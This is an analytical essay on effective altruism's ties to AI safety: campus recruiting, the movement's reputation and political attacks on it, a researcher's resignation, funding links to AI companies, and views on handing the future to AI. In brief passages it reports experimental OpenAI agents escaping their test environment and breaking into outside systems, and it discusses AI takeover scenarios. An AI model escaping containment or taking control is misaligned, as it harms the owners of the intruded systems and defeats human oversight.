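| People | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At introductory events, general programme | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| At introductory events, pilot universities | 205 | 638 |
| Completing an introductory course, general programme | about 650 | about 700 |
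| Completing an introductory course, pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
| Highly engaged, general programme | about 200 | about 275 |
| Highly engaged, pilot universities | 36 | 84 |

Course completions rose by about 23% overall, and about 70% of the increase came from the pilot universities, which the centre prioritised. So the centre's effort explains much of the recovery, which may therefore be weaker evidence of what students want. The table also leaves out AI safety groups, which may have grown faster, so it is compatible with MacAskill's remark that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups.

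The EA club at the University of Pennsylvania went through both the decline and the revival. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports that Hazem Hassan, a new student from Egypt, joined the club's online chat and found nobody there. By 2024 all the old organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan rebuilt the club and became its president. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and give his income away, but he too is now considering a career in AI safety.

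### What might get lost

Michael Plant, answering Barnes's proposal, compared EA to a university. People come to learn what they could do with their lives, then leave to do it. The university still matters because new students keep arriving. Plant expected AI safety to form its own ecosystem and didn't see that as a threat to EA. But he added that some people have to stay to show newcomers the options, and at Penn nobody did. His comparison also leaves out students who go straight to an AI safety group without going through EA.

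Jelle Donders, replying to Zabel, feared that students who joined because of existential risk would think more narrowly. Donders argued that people who want to do the most good will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority and notice when it stops being one, while those who joined because of it have less reason to keep checking. Another commenter suggested that if EA had settled on a fixed message in the early 2010s, when its best idea was giving to effective charities, it might have taken much longer to recognise the importance of AI.

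This is a good argument for keeping some people in a movement that compares causes, but a weaker one for keeping AI safety inside that movement, because the Columbia student was complaining of this same narrowness in an EA group. An AI safety group at least lets students know from the start what it is for.

By November 2023 Barnes himself had misgivings about dropping the philosophy. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) notes that EA organisations were replacing "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks", meaning vast disasters whether or not humanity would recover from them. Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist community team accordingly. Barnes thought two kinds of work might suffer. One was preventing disasters that would kill everyone, which longtermists consider far worse than disasters that would kill 99% of people, if the survivors could rebuild. The other was improving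 the future once humanity has survived, which longtermists, including Ord, also care about. Someone who joined only to prevent catastrophes has no particular reason to work on that.

Barnes also thought it "somewhat deceptive" to change the message for public relations while keeping the old motives. Zabel answered that public relations was not her main reason, and that she had drafted her memo in the summer of 2022. Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, replied that she did the work and was not a longtermist. Her reply shows that the new language isn't merely a front, but it doesn't answer Barnes's worry about how good the future will be. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* concedes that efforts to improve the far future, beyond ensuring that there is one, probably do need longtermism. MacAskill is less worried because he expects AI to change the world so quickly that a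 common-sense amount of concern for future generations would justify most of this work.

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay, argues that people who came to AI through EA and now call themselves simply "people working on AI safety" risk losing sight of why they came. In its account, an organisation softens its message to attract talented staff and win meetings with officials, intending to use the influence later for what it really cares about, but by then it has new colleagues, new habits and a position to protect. The essay compares this to an idealist's career in politics. Its evidence is thin. The author had met several people who finished an introductory AI safety course apparently unaware of existential risk. The essay also describes a retreat of about 25 people where only three or four were vegetarian, when the author would have expected 70% before 2023, but it labels the story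 as fictionalised. Koehler replied that there were "some concerning signs", but had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the prevailing plans were best for the world.

### How two institutions answered

The essay's clearest example of the trend was 80,000 Hours, which had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025, the charity announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its staff thought that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there was a brief chance to influence it before laws and norms settled. The charity would keep old articles on other causes online but write almost no new ones, set a higher bar for listing jobs in those causes, and do less to build EA. It would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, so it would still cover pandemics where AI made them more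 dangerous.

One critic would have preferred a new organisation for AI, so that the old one could keep its broad audience and the trust it had built over thirteen years. One of the staff replied that they had considered a separate website but had limited time and money, and that the existing site did not convey how urgent they believed AI to be.

80,000 Hours did not renounce EA. Its staff said they had used EA's values to make the decision, and that those values matter most in jobs where people can do great harm by accident, such as jobs at AI companies. On 1 April 2025 the charity became legally independent of Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that had housed it (80,000 Hours, 2025). By early 2026 it had 50 staff and was preparing a new edition of its career guide with two added chapters on AI, according to its *Half-year update*.

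The Centre for Effective Altruism, by contrast, teaches people a way of deciding how to do good and leaves them to reach their own answers. Its board was open to a change of direction when it searched for a new chief executive, but Zach Robinson, who took the job in 2024, kept this approach and set it out that August in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*. "EA is not AI safety," he wrote, though he thought that recruiting for particular causes was also valuable and that other organisations should do it.

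Robinson's own experience is weak evidence against Zabel's view. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Robinson thought the concern was a delusion of privileged "tech bros". He changed his mind only after working at Open Philanthropy, where the people who disagreed with him were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He granted that other people might have the opposite experience and be bored by philosophy but gripped by a cause.

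The policy has never given every cause equal time. At the centre's EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content dealt with matters common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% covered existential risk, 21% global health and 15% animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to go on receiving the most attention, but admitted that the centre's reasoning might be circular, because it consults leading figures in EA about priorities and their answers influence whom it consults next. As a safeguard, a commenter proposed that the centre stop judging organisers by the causes their recruits choose. That would also have removed one of the pressures MacAskill had identified in local groups.

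*Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by Robinson and the centre's chief of staff, reaffirms the policy. The centre grew from 42 to 66 staff in 2025 and aims to increase participation in EA by at least 10–15% in 2026, with more ambitious targets from 2027. The two organisations now divide the work roughly as Barnes described, except that both still rely on EA's ideas.

### Did MacAskill change his mind?

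In 2025 MacAskill wrote that Zabel's advice may have been right when she gave it, but that the change had since gone too far. He called the shift from EA groups to AI safety groups on campuses "probably an error, at least in extent", and thought reforming EA was more promising than starting a wholly new movement. This seems to be a retreat from his position in 2023, when he wanted AI safety to have its own movement.

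On separation, though, the two positions are compatible. By 2025 AI safety had the independent institutions he had asked for, and he did not propose undoing that independence. His doubts about a new movement concerned the problems that AI safety leaves out, which he wanted EA to take on. He favoured having both kinds of group on campuses, with joint events.

MacAskill changed his mind about how much of EA should be about AI. In 2023 he wanted EA to give more room to the question of how to do the most good, and less to "one increasingly common answer". In 2025 he wanted perhaps half of EA's online debate to be about the transition to a world with AGI. He would say that AI is no longer one cause among several, because it will affect global poverty and everything else people in EA care about. That may well be true, but it will not reassure a student who joined EA to work on malaria and already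 felt outnumbered in 2023.

His argument for EA groups on campus depends on timing. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. If AGI arrives soon afterwards, there will be little time left for technical research, but questions about power or the rights of AI systems will remain open. He accepted, however, that AI safety recruitment is booming and that a campus with only an EA group would miss the boom. A university with enough volunteers can run both groups. If there is only one organiser, who wants to find technical researchers quickly, the applications at MIT favour starting with AI safety, although they are flawed evidence.

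## Does the effective altruism name cost AI safety support?

An AI safety group that recruits on its own must still decide what to say about effective altruism. Its founders may have met through EA, and its main funder may well be Coefficient Giving. People in the field often worry that the connection loses them support. Members of the public who dislike EA might think less of AI safety. Officials and journalists might discount what a researcher tells them once they learn that the researcher is an effective altruist. Opponents might also use the name to dismiss an argument without answering it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a minister's adviser might reject a report because of its link to EA even if most voters have never heard of EA.

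### How EA became a target

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had used billions of dollars of customers' money for their own purposes. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Because he had said he was getting rich to give the money away, critics could blame the fraud on EA's philosophy.

A month after the bankruptcy, Gebru (2022), a computer scientist known for work on the harms of existing AI systems, criticized EA in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She described EA as overwhelmingly white and male and argued that it was driving AI research into a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". These criticisms had little to do with cryptocurrency.

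In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Some of the directors had ties to EA. MacAskill says EA is controversial partly because of the tech industry's anger over the firing, the left's dislike of EA's billionaires, and the right's reaction to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", implying that warning people about AI had become a business.

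By September 2026, government accounts were attacking effective altruism (EA). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just issued loud warnings about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called EA's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, noted that several of the administration's top voices had attacked EA in the same week. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

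Conservative writers and activists joined in. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, tied Anthropic to FTX, which had once invested in it. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were also trying to make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the face of AI "doomerism". In October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

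These critics contradict each other. Trump's officials accuse EA of trying to hold the AI industry back, while Gebru and Gyauch-Lewis accuse it of serving the industry or its owners. Dropping the name would satisfy neither side, because both object to what they think the people behind it are doing.

### What the public knows and thinks

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism (EA) was in early 2025. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April. About 12% said they had heard of EA, but 8% said the same of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. When asked to explain EA, only 1–2% showed some knowledge of it, and fewer than 1% clearly described one of its main ideas or mentioned a person or scandal linked to it.

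The FTX scandal doesn't seem to have made EA famous. Polls taken between May 2022 and October 2023 found no dramatic rise in awareness, according to a report carried by the Nonlinear Library, an audio feed of EA Forum posts. In the last poll, about 16% of American adults claimed to know the name, 3% passed a basic check and 1% passed a stricter one. The pollsters warned that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know a name.

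In 2025, 65% to 70% of people who knew of EA felt positive about it, and 20% to 28% felt negative. FTX appears to have done some damage to EA's reputation within this group. Those who had also heard of the exchange rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Jamie E warned that this difference doesn't mean news of FTX would turn EA's admirers against it. Some of the critics may have heard of EA only because of the scandal.

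The sample behind these attitudes is only 56 people (1% of 5,600), which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. *Pulse 2024*, the previous wave of the survey, covered 4,890 adults and found that only 51% of the best-informed group were positive and 38% negative. Chance could easily explain the large apparent improvement by 2025. The figures are still enough to show that informed hostility was rare, since 28% of 2% is less than 0.6% of all adults.

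The researchers also read a short description of EA to people who had not heard of it. About 57% liked it, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. The year before, 64% had liked it and 9% had disliked it, so opinion had shifted mainly from approval to indifference. Approval fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Only half of Republicans liked the description, compared with 67% of Democrats. The description was friendly, beginning with finding the most effective ways of doing good and mentioning AI only at the end.

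All these surveys came before the Pentagon's slogan. More people have surely heard of EA since, many of them probably from someone attacking it.

### Would another name do better?

Rethink Priorities, which ran the Pulse surveys, has also tested how much people like different names, in three pilot studies that Open Philanthropy partly funded. In one, about 1,200 British adults saw several names with short descriptions and rated each from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). The right-hand column gives the estimated share of people who would rate AI safety higher than the alternative, so 50% would mean no difference.

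| Name | Average rating | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

AI safety scored modestly higher than effective altruism, which scored about the same as effective giving. Longtermism scored much lower than any other name. These results support Claire Zabel's advice to recruit by talking about the risk itself, although respondents compared the names side by side, which people rarely do in ordinary life.

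In an American study, researchers divided about 2,100 people into three groups. One saw only names, one only descriptions, and one both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, largely because more people gave a neutral answer when they didn't know what the name meant. Some respondents saw the same description under either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a name, but it didn't include the name "effective altruism".

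Guesses about names are a poor substitute for such tests. The researchers invited bets on six of their comparisons, and the favourite lost in four. For example, traders gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating "AI safety" in Britain, but it lost.

Other experiments have changed the message instead of the name. In Rethink Priorities' remaining pilot, about 1,400 Americans read either moderate or more controversial descriptions of various causes. For AI, the moderate description was about safety "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one was about human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, though the gap varied a lot between causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and favours talking about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. A campaign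 that changed its name but kept talking about extinction might therefore gain little.

No recent published study seems to isolate the effect of the EA name on support for AI policy. Researchers could easily test this by showing two randomly assigned groups the same proposal, such as compulsory safety tests for AI models, and telling only one group that effective altruists back it. With about 1,500 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%. Telling a third group that "wealthy donors" back the proposal would help separate dislike of the name from dislike of rich people's money.

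### Do officials and journalists listen less?

The Trump administration's hostility to EA is weaker evidence than it looks that the name puts officials off, because the administration had its own reasons for opposing AI regulation, including competition with China and fear for the stock market. Forlini describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit public anxiety before it "hardens into legislation". If that is right, officials attacked EA because they already opposed regulation. An official who liked a proposal until learning who had written it would be better evidence. There may well be such officials, but they would have little reason to say so publicly.

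Members of Congress were willing to act in July 2026, even on dangers that EA had warned about for years. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the source of this chronology, is a hostile article in the conservative Stanford Review which argues that EA's network exploited the incident. The bills came two months before the administration's campaign, so they can't show whether Republicans would now be more wary.

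Writers can mock the AI safety community without relying much on the effective altruism name. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that spends its drone safety budget on bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while aviation experts lose their jobs. Greenwood complains that AI safety researchers share houses, parties and reading lists with the people they are supposed to check, and neglect harms such as scams and lost jobs. Researchers who stopped using the words "effective altruism" would still be open to these criticisms.

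### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He also accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

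The blogger paddo put the thread's views at 169 million, 28 times those of an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

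A week later Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI and has little patience with "doomers", offered another account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He argues that Coxon was a long-standing believer who joined the companies to change them from inside, rather than someone who became alarmed by what he was building. In Goertzel's telling, Coxon then chose his moment to leave with the help of an EA network skilled at handling the media.

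Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received EA grants. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits, says he received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He also points out that 80,000 Hours has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies, and that Coxon wants to work in public communication about AI next.

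If these details are right, Coxon had links to EA before he worked on large AI models, but they don't show that anybody planned his resignation with him. Goertzel infers that from Coxon's background and the timing, and says only that the timing "probably" was no great coincidence. 80,000 Hours' advice is public, so following it isn't evidence of a plot. The timing also cost Coxon money. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere.

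Wang's broader charge has the same weakness. By 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. Wang links Guidelight to EA partly through one of its leaders, Page Hedley, who opened an EA Forum account in 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and worked at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley arrived.

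These connections are real, and the letter had organisers. But EA's donors fund so much of the field that almost anyone who organised such a letter would have some connection to EA, whether or not there was a secret plan.

Goertzel has a fair point about how people should interpret Coxon's resignation. Someone who already feared AI would probably have found something alarming at any leading company, so outsiders can learn less about conditions there from his departure than from a former sceptic's. Readers had good reason to want to know about his background, but it has no bearing on whether the companies are racing towards self-improving AI, which people can check without trusting him.

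A critic could also dismiss Hubinger's agreement, because he is on Caleb Parikh's list of influential people who are at least close to EA. Concern about AI led many of the best-informed people into EA's circles years ago, so dismissing everyone with a connection to EA would exclude most of the people who have studied the danger longest.

The public does not seem to have found the dismissals very persuasive. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. But people also saw Coxon's thread and news of AI agents hacking into other organisations in that period, which may have outweighed any effect the campaign had.

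### Defend the name, drop it or disclose it?

MacAskill thinks EA should stop worrying about its brand. After FTX, he argues, its leaders adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for EA's image instead of which ideas were true and important. In his view, this did little except make EA's online debates less lively and convince more people that the movement was finished. He thinks EA will be controversial whatever it does, so a little more controversy does it less harm than before.

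That is reasonable advice for EA, but less so for an AI safety campaign that needs public support. The backlashes MacAskill lists came from politicians, the tech industry and critics of billionaires. Judging by the Pulse surveys, most voters still had no opinion of EA that a scandal could damage. A new campaign that publicly used EA's name would be drawn into disputes its supporters had no part in.

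In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) thinks the public is judging EA by its loudest minority. She says most of the AI safety people she knows work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. She says only one wing puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, and she suspects some of its members exaggerate their certainty to spur others into action. She also points to EA's record outside AI, including the roughly 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates it has helped save.

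Olvera bases her picture of the field on her own acquaintances, and the critics also target people with more moderate views. Hubinger, for example, put the risk of extinction this decade at more than 10%, which is far below 50% but still alarming. Olvera's essay may persuade readers that effective altruists are decent people, but it does less to persuade a sceptical official to accept what they say about AI.

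*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026) presents a reply by the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch EA and makes a similar argument. Singer says that a memo circulating in the White House accused EA of "putting shrimp over families", and he responds by citing the lives that its donations have saved. He also cites *The Economist* as saying that most people familiar with EA's ideas support it, but he doesn't say who was asked or when. On AI, he answers more directly that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not obey people, and that the recent hacks have proved them right.

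Groups that drop the effective altruism name and hide their links to the movement may be found out. Tom Barnes worried about the deception itself, and the Coxon affair suggests that it is also risky in practice. Goertzel says there is nothing wrong with viewing AI companies from an EA perspective, but objects that this was "not how he presented himself". Wang went back eleven years to find a forum account. With critics this thorough, a group that hides its links will probably be criticized for dishonesty as well as for the links.

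A group can disclose its links to EA without recruiting under that name. It can call itself an AI safety organisation, a choice the British ratings mildly support, and list its funders on its website. But disclosure won't stop the attacks. Encode AI publishes a list of its financial supporters, and Wang used that list as evidence against the group.

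## Is effective altruism too close to the AI companies?

Publishing a donor's name reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Some critics think EA has too many conflicts to lead opposition to AI companies that its members work for, advise and fund. Unlike the officials and columnists who use "EA" as an insult, these critics fear advanced AI as much as anyone in EA does.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US put the charge most bluntly in September 2025, when she called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She told Koehler that Anthropic's agenda is never open to renegotiation, and blamed 80,000 Hours for teaching people that the answer is a high-powered job working with AI companies. She was also angry that effective altruists had sneered at a book that might have rallied the public, and thought young members feared that agreeing with it would make them look unsophisticated.

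In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) adds a complaint about beliefs. Williams argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and is also too open to handing the future to AI, so humanists should take the lead. These complaints need separate answers, because a group could refuse all industry money and still be full of people who would be content to hand the future to AI.

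### Careers and friendships

A company can influence a movement just by hiring from it. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to soften their criticism of it now. To show that this happens, a researcher would need to track where people trained through EA take jobs and compare what they said about the companies before and after they were hired.

Nobody in the argument under Koehler's memo had such a count. Ben West roughly estimated that effective altruists are a small minority of the companies' trust and safety teams and a large majority of the people on the least glamorous safety projects. He admitted that effective altruists who prefer the status, pay and comfort of the leading companies often annoy him. Elmore answered that in theory there is plenty of useful technical work elsewhere, but in practice the companies attract the people EA trains. She thought this also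 changes the culture for everyone else.

West and Elmore could both be right, because West was describing who does each kind of job and Elmore was describing where effective altruists work. Suppose there are 50 unglamorous jobs and 400 jobs on company teams. If effective altruists fill 80% of the unglamorous jobs and 20% of the company ones, 40 do unglamorous work and 80 work for the companies.

It is easy to find people who have moved from effective altruist organisations to AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes joining the foundation in 2019 and later leading its team investigating how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic about two weeks later, helping design the character of its AI model, Claude. He showed his essay to both organisations'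 communications staff before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself. If people at the field's largest funder can expect to work for Anthropic next, outsiders will reasonably wonder how tough they are willing to be on the company, even though a safety researcher may well do more good by shaping Claude than by writing reports.

Effective altruists and people at the AI companies have unusually close personal ties. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, lists several in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of EA's central organisations and now works on strategy at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality, was once married to William MacAskill. Hendrycks also says that effective altruists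 hold the main alignment leadership positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Hendrycks gives no example of one of these relationships changing a decision, such as a grant-maker sparing a friend's company from criticism, that would be evidence of harm. But judges and trustees step aside from cases involving relatives even when nobody has shown they are biased, because outsiders can't check. EA's funders could adopt the same rule and require a waiting period before their staff join a company whose critics they fund.

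### Who pays for AI safety?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and EA itself (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff say they expect to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026. That is more than fifteen times the $64 million that *Field Building Analysis* counted for 2024, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

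The foundation provided roughly half of the field's funding in 2024, but nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for its current share. *Longtermist Funders*, an online wiki, gives the foundation's share as about 60% of funding from outside the companies, but it also puts the foundation's total giving at a little over $4 billion, so its figures are probably old. The foundation's staff also advise dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give, so a group that Good Ventures turns down may find that the next donor asks the same people for advice.

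That advice can also help such a group. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support" some areas and organisations, and encourages other donors to fund them. Coefficient Giving's staff say they can typically offer those donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. If Good Ventures funded purely on merit, it would move money towards the better opportunities until the gap closed, so something else must be limiting its choices. That could be politics, reputation or the tastes of its own donors. To show that the cause is loyalty to AI companies, someone would have to compare applications of similar quality from groups that criticise the companies and groups that don't.

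From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that EA money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. In AI safety, this would mean that few grant recipients are independent enough of their donors to criticise them.

The grants also pay for scrutiny of the companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). An investigator with that much money from elsewhere can risk displeasing OpenAI. But Stan points out that as donors' wealth comes to depend on AI companies, the budget for scrutinising those companies will too.

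### What the Anthropic listing released

Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit they haven't named, so that they would not profit personally. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also invested in AI companies and funds AI safety, deals with the conflict of interest by having other people choose his grants.

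These precautions help, but donors can still want AI shares to rise even if they don't plan to spend the money on themselves. Someone who hopes to give away a billion dollars will find it harder to support a law that would halve that amount. So will the people who hope to receive the money, even if they own no shares.

Anthropic's listing greatly increased the sums involved. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. By 23 November the shares were trading at $87.64 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The money raised went to Anthropic. The money for charity is almost all still in shares, including 5% of the company, which Anthropic has put into a subsidiary called the Public Benefit Fund. The values below use the 23 November price, and those for the employees' pledges and the match are estimates.

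| Source | Value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable |
| Employees' pledges | about $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | about $49 billion | Depends on the pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | Some after about six months, the rest within a year |

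Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, so a little money may already be moving. The founders' pledge is the largest item and the least certain. Anthropic's filing with the financial regulator describes it as "voluntary, revocable", and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at about two-thirds of its present worth. It has grown since then because the shares rose, and nobody has promised any more.

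Parts of the scheme reward charities for Anthropic's success. The company gives three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, so a charity promised $1 million of that employee's stock could receive $4 million in total. The board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, which would next happen at about $124.50 a share.

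In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the IPO to send billions to EA. EA may well get billions, but Anthropic's announced gifts so far are mostly conventional. They include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for fellowships that place young workers at non-profits. Many employees will choose their own causes. A group that wants to halt Anthropic's work can ask these employees for money, though asking will be awkward.

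### How a fall in AI shares reaches a campaign

A hypothetical advocacy group spends $1.5 million a year, with $500,000 coming from its members and $1 million from one donor. Each year the donor gives away 5% of a $100 million charitable fund, which holds $80 million in AI shares and $20 million in bonds. Then AI shares lose half their value.

| | Before | All grants cut equally | $2 million already promised to others |
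|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's fund | $100m | $60m | $60m |
| Donor's giving that year | $5m | $3m | $3m |
| Grant to the group | $1m | $0.6m | $0.33m |
| Group's budget | $1.5m | $1.1m | $0.83m |
| Change in budget | – | −27% | −44% |

The group does worse in the last column because the donor must keep the earlier promises, which leaves $1 million instead of $3 million for everyone else. Newer and more controversial groups are less likely to have a written promise, so they would probably bear most of the cuts.

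If the group persuaded Congress to pause AI development, the pause itself might cause the fall in share prices. The group would then lose a quarter or more of its income just when it needed staff to defend the new law. Its leaders might still campaign for a pause, but they would know about this risk.

Donors have some reason to hold AI shares, because if AI progresses faster than expected, the shares will probably rise and provide more money for safety when the danger is greatest. This works less well for campaigning than for research, because share prices can also collapse in a financial panic while the technology keeps improving. A donor who wanted to protect a campaign could sell some shares as soon as the rules allow and pay several years' grants in advance.

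### Would EA hand the future to machines?

Hendrycks's main argument is about the beliefs of people at AI companies. He says many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever or whatever has it. If AI systems could feel pleasure and produce more of it than humans from the same electricity, this view would favour giving them the resources. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest.

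Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries that some might still put human survival at risk. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, employees who believed that AI systems would govern better might release AIs capable of taking control.

A survey could test this by putting that scenario to effective altruists, other AI staff and the public. Hendrycks relies instead on estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks roughly 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they believe machines would be morally better than people, and another 5% because they believe AI will be fitter to survive. This is much weaker evidence, since these are one person's guesses about the whole profession and don't show that effective altruists are more likely to hold such views.

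Hendrycks also quotes Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at the research group Forethought and argues openly for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, is quoted as writing that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. So at least one person near EA's centre holds the view that alarms Williams. The number of others who agree is unknown.

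In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* on the EA Forum, one commenter replied that EA is almost obsessively concerned with human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another replied that even someone who would welcome happy AI successors must first solve alignment, since a misaligned AI would pursue an arbitrary goal instead of anyone's wellbeing.

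This suggests that utilitarians and humanists can work together to prevent an AI takeover, and would mostly disagree about what comes after. MacAskill wants EA to do more about what comes after, by working on the rights and welfare of AI systems. Koehler thinks EA's willingness to ask whether AIs should have rights is one of its strengths, while Hendrycks sees it as a warning sign. A movement that needs the public's trust can study the question, but would be wise to say plainly that voters should decide it.

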